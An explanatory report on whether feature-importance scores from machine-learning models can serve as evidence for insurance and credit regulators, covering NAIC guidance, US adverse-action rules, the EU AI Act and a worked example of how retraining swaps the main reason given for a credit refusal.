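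The networks had only two layers of 16 units and the forests had five or six trees, so the times may be much longer for the models that large lenders use. The system also covers only single predictions. Even at 1.17 minutes per proof, the average for one of the faster variants, explanations for 1,000 people would take about 20 hours on the same machine without parallel processing. A global score would also require proof that the owner hadn't picked the 1,000 people.

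ExpProof prevents an owner from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but the owner can still commit to a model trained to give innocent-looking explanations. The proof would correctly confirm that the explanations came from that model. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this also requires a proof of training.

*ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost. The owner proves that the model results from running the stated training algorithm on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. This rules out changes to the model after training, but the dataset may still be unrepresentative or doctored. Honest training can also produce different importance scores. With the two identical sensors, a proof of training would be equally valid for a model that ignores X₁ and one that relies only on X₁.

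## Insurance and credit: importance reports as regulatory evidence

In the United States, a state regulator who reviews an insurer's pricing model relies largely on documents that the insurer supplies, including importance plots. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a non-profit that assists state regulators, publishes guidance on what to ask for. In December 2020, one of its committees adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Advances White Paper*. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), a later appendix on random forests and boosted trees, covers car and home insurance.

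The appendix grades each item from level 1, needed to begin a review, to level 4, needed only if serious concerns remain. These items bear most directly on importance reports:

| What the regulator should obtain | Level |
|---|---|
| Importance plots, and a description of how the insurer calculated importance | 1 |
| At least one plot for every input, and a rational explanation of how the input relates to the target | 1 |
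| Documentation from which someone can reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer | 1 |
| Evidence that predictions match observed averages, input by input | 2 |
| A correlation matrix of all the inputs | 3 |
| A list of inputs the insurer considered and rejected, with reasons | 4 |

None of this is law. NAIC states that not every item is required in every filing, and each state applies its own statutes. In a draft manual for its model reviewers, NAIC (2025) adds that its staff have no regulatory authority, do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and do not assess disparate impact (a worse effect on a protected group, whether or not the insurer intended it).

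### What the insurance documents can answer

The importance plot shows which inputs this model uses, and a global score is suited to that. The insurer has to say how it calculated the score, but NAIC doesn't prescribe a method. To reproduce the plot, a regulator would also need to know which rows the insurer used, how it coded the inputs and, for SHAP values, the background sample and the output scale. NAIC does ask insurers to explain any grouping of values before modelling, which covers part of this.

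NAIC also suggests looking first at the lowest-scoring inputs to find ones that contribute little. Whether a good model needs an input is a different question, and the plot isn't enough to answer it. NAIC warns in the appendix that an input may score low because it is correlated with others, and may still be useful in combination with them. To find out whether the input is needed, the insurer has to retrain the model without it, retrain again without the inputs correlated with it, and compare the errors.

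NAIC puts the correlation matrix only at level 3 because it considers high correlation less of a problem for tree-based models than for generalised linear models, the traditional pricing formulas. That may be true of predictions, but not of importance scores. The perimeter and area of tumour nuclei, for example, swapped places in the ranking when boosted trees were retrained. A reviewer who stops at level 1 would see the ranking but not which inputs could have changed places. The matrix would be more useful if insurers filed it with the plot. NAIC also asks how the insurer tested the model's stability over time and what sensitivity tests it ran on the training settings, but not whether the ranking changes with a new random seed.

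The rational explanation concerns why an input is related to actual losses. NAIC accepts partial dependence, accumulated local effects or Shapley plots, and cautions that partial dependence assumes an input is independent of the others. All three show the model's predictions, but the regulator wants to know about claims. Comparing predictions with observed averages is more informative because it uses real outcomes, but even a close match doesn't explain that relationship, so the explanation has to come from outside the model. For instance, if an insurer used theft data to predict wind damage, NAIC would expect it to justify that choice.

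Insurers and regulators have disagreed about how strong the explanation must be. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, objected in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that the draft white paper would have regulators demand a causal or intuitive link for every rating factor, and apply a disparate-impact standard, with no basis in law. According to the 2022 appendix, which is milder on the first point, possible causes may be relevant but proving causation is neither practical nor expected. A plausible explanation is a weak test in any case, because a competent actuary can usually supply one for either of two correlated inputs, and the regulator still can't tell which of them drives losses.

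### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a US lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific, principal reasons. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) issued a circular, a statement of how it interprets the law, confirming that this duty applies even when a lender relies on complex algorithms. According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lenders must give precise reasons even if their model is too opaque for them to identify those reasons.

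In a second circular, the bureau said that lenders who use artificial intelligence may not tick a reason from the checklist on its sample forms if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused credit (CFPB, 2023).

Neither circular is in force in late 2026. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports general reasons for the withdrawal: even lawful guidance should go, and should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. Withdrawing the circulars did not change the statute or regulation they interpreted, so a lender must still give specific reasons, but it no longer has the bureau's published view of how that duty applies to complex models.

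The rule requires an account of what this model used for one applicant. A global ranking can't provide that, even if it is perfectly accurate and never changes.

### One refusal, two models

Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which they say typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. They write that across 20 retrained models, each input could be the top driver about half the time, so the reasons in a lender's refusal notice would depend on the random seed. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement, but we can work out how much would change in a simple case.

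Let X₁ measure how low an applicant's income is and X₂ how high their debt ratio is. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose the true risk depends equally on the two. Two training runs give

Model A: risk = 0.55X₁ + 0.45X₂

Model B: risk = 0.45X₁ + 0.55X₂

By symmetry, the models have the same expected error. The lender refuses the 20% of applicants with the highest risk, those scoring above about 0.80 in either model. Global SHAP importance is 0.44 for income and 0.36 for debt in model A, and the other way round in model B, so the top-ranked feature changes from income to debt. Yet the lender's decision differs between the models for only about 1.5% of applicants.

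Here are three applicants whom both models refuse. The contributions are SHAP values with all applicants as the background.

| Applicant | X₁, X₂ | Model A: income, debt | Model B: income, debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.10, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.55 |
| Joe | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.55, 0.90 | 0.45, 1.10 |
| Kim | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.83, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.83 |

Under both models, Ines's main reason is her income and Joe's is his debt. If the lender copied the top of model A's global ranking into its notices, it would wrongly tell Joe that income was his main problem. With model B's ranking, it would make the same kind of mistake with Ines.

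The main reason for Kim's refusal depends on the training run. Income is the main reason under model A when 0.55X₁ is greater than 0.45X₂, but under model B only when 0.45X₁ is greater than 0.55X₂. The main reason therefore changes for refused applicants whose X₂ is between 0.82 and 1.22 times their X₁. They are about a third of the applicants both models refuse, far more than the 1.5% whose decision changes.

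So Caraker and colleagues are right that notices can change with the seed, though here most would not. A notice that would change can still be correct. If model A refused Kim, income contributed more in the model that made the decision, and later retraining doesn't alter that. Giving Kim both reasons is sensible because it is accurate under either model. This is harder if the notice lists only a few reasons and other inputs are also candidates.

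### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system and put it on the market, to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. They must also supply instructions that describe its limitations. Article 86 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. A person significantly affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision from the deployer (European Commission, *Article 86*).

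Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not pricing the car and home insurance that the NAIC appendix deals with.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the dates:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
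| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 keeps its original date because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the article is in Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows. On paper, the right to an explanation already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and they don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

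Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Operators include deployers, so this exception could limit Article 86 as well as Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

A borrower who is refused credit may already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't otherwise provide that right. AlgoSoc, writing shortly before the AI Act was adopted, cites an opinion in which an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's highest court, interprets the existing right to information about automated decisions as including the reasons for a particular result.

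Like the US rule, Article 86 concerns individual decisions. A global score could help describe the system's general role, but not the main elements of a particular refusal. The consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to include more than the article specifies. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that they should cover the specific data used and how the data led to the outcome, so that people can recognise and challenge violations of their rights.

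### Must a provider disclose unstable scores?

Caraker and colleagues claim that unstable rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). They say this provision covers circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The claim merges two points of the article. Point (ii) covers circumstances that may affect the system's expected accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights come under point (iii), which covers only circumstances related to the system's intended use or foreseeable misuse.

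The argument is weak under point (ii). Models A and B are equally accurate, so a change in ranking doesn't indicate a change in accuracy. The argument fits robustness better, but the article refers to the robustness of the system a customer receives. That system is one trained model, and its ranking stays the same even if another seed would have produced a different ranking.

Point (iii) offers a better argument, at least for some products. Suppose a provider sells a credit model that prints reasons for each refusal, and banks pass these on to applicants. If an update changes the first reason for a third of refused applicants but hardly changes the decisions, some people may try to fix the wrong thing or contest the wrong fact. That is arguably a risk to their rights. Other points in the same list require providers to describe, where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output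 and how deployers should interpret that output. The limits of the printed reasons would belong in those descriptions.

The instability is foreseeable in general, since it appeared in 52 of the 77 datasets in Caraker and colleagues' survey. A provider can test whether it affects a given product by retraining the model a few times. We therefore think the duty to disclose is plausible for a product that supplies reasons. If the provider used SHAP charts only during development and no customer sees them, it is hard to find a duty in the text. The question will not seriously arise for credit models before December 2027.

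### Errors and leaked answers

The best case for keeping importance reports is that they can expose leaks in the data, which depends little on ranking the inputs correctly. Suppose an insurer wants to predict which policies will lead to a claim, and its data include the date of each customer's last phone call. People who have an accident phone their insurer, so the date partly reveals who will claim. The model will be very accurate on held-out data, which contain the same leak, but it will fail on new customers, because any accident and the call about it haven't happened yet. An importance report would probably put the call date near the top, where anyone who knows the business would question it.

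For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the call ranks first or third. An analyst can check a false alarm in an hour or so. The main danger is a second leaked column, such as the date of the last letter. The two columns could split their permutation importance, like the two identical sensors, and each would have almost no conditional importance. An analyst looking for leaks should therefore use unconditional scores and shuffle suspicious columns together.

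NAIC similarly uses importance to decide where reviewers should look. Ideally, regulators would compare predicted and observed averages for every input. When time is short, they should focus on inputs with high or low importance, inputs with no intuitive link to losses, and possible proxies for a protected characteristic. This seems a reasonable use of an imperfect ranking, particularly because the last two groups are reviewed regardless of their scores.

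### Outcome tests and readable models

Importance reports are much weaker as evidence that a model does not discriminate. A low score for a sensitive input doesn't rule out that other inputs stand in for it, and the model's owner may have deliberately produced the low score. Caraker and colleagues make too broad a claim when they call SHAP-based audits for such stand-ins "provably unreliable" under correlated inputs and liken the audits' conclusions to a coin flip. The odds are even only when the inputs are about equally important, and an auditor who examines one deployed model doesn't need the result to hold for models trained with other random seeds.

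A regulator concerned about discrimination should compare outcomes between groups instead of relying on an importance plot. In US insurance, however, that comparison is legally disputed. NAMIC objected partly to the disparate-impact standard itself, and NAIC's reviewers leave disparate-impact analysis out. If a state doesn't test for disparate impact either, its regulator may be tempted to take the importance plot as evidence that a model doesn't discriminate, which the plot can't show.

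To answer the narrower question of how a price responds to one input, a regulator can use the documentation for reproducing rates to price pairs of cases that differ only in that input. The NAIC suggests a spreadsheet calculator for complex plans and notes that a regulator could use it to test small changes.

The remaining alternative is to require models that people can read. A lender with a short scoring formula can see exactly what each input contributed to a refusal, so there is no doubt about whether the explanation matches the model. But the explanation can still change when the model is retrained. Models A and B are both readable formulas, and retraining moved the main driver from income to debt.

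A readable formula makes this problem easier to address. The lender can see that the two sets of weights fit the data almost equally well, and can set both weights to 0.5, which is also the most accurate choice in this example. Ines's main reason is then her income, Joe's is his debt, and Kim's notice lists income and debt as equal reasons.
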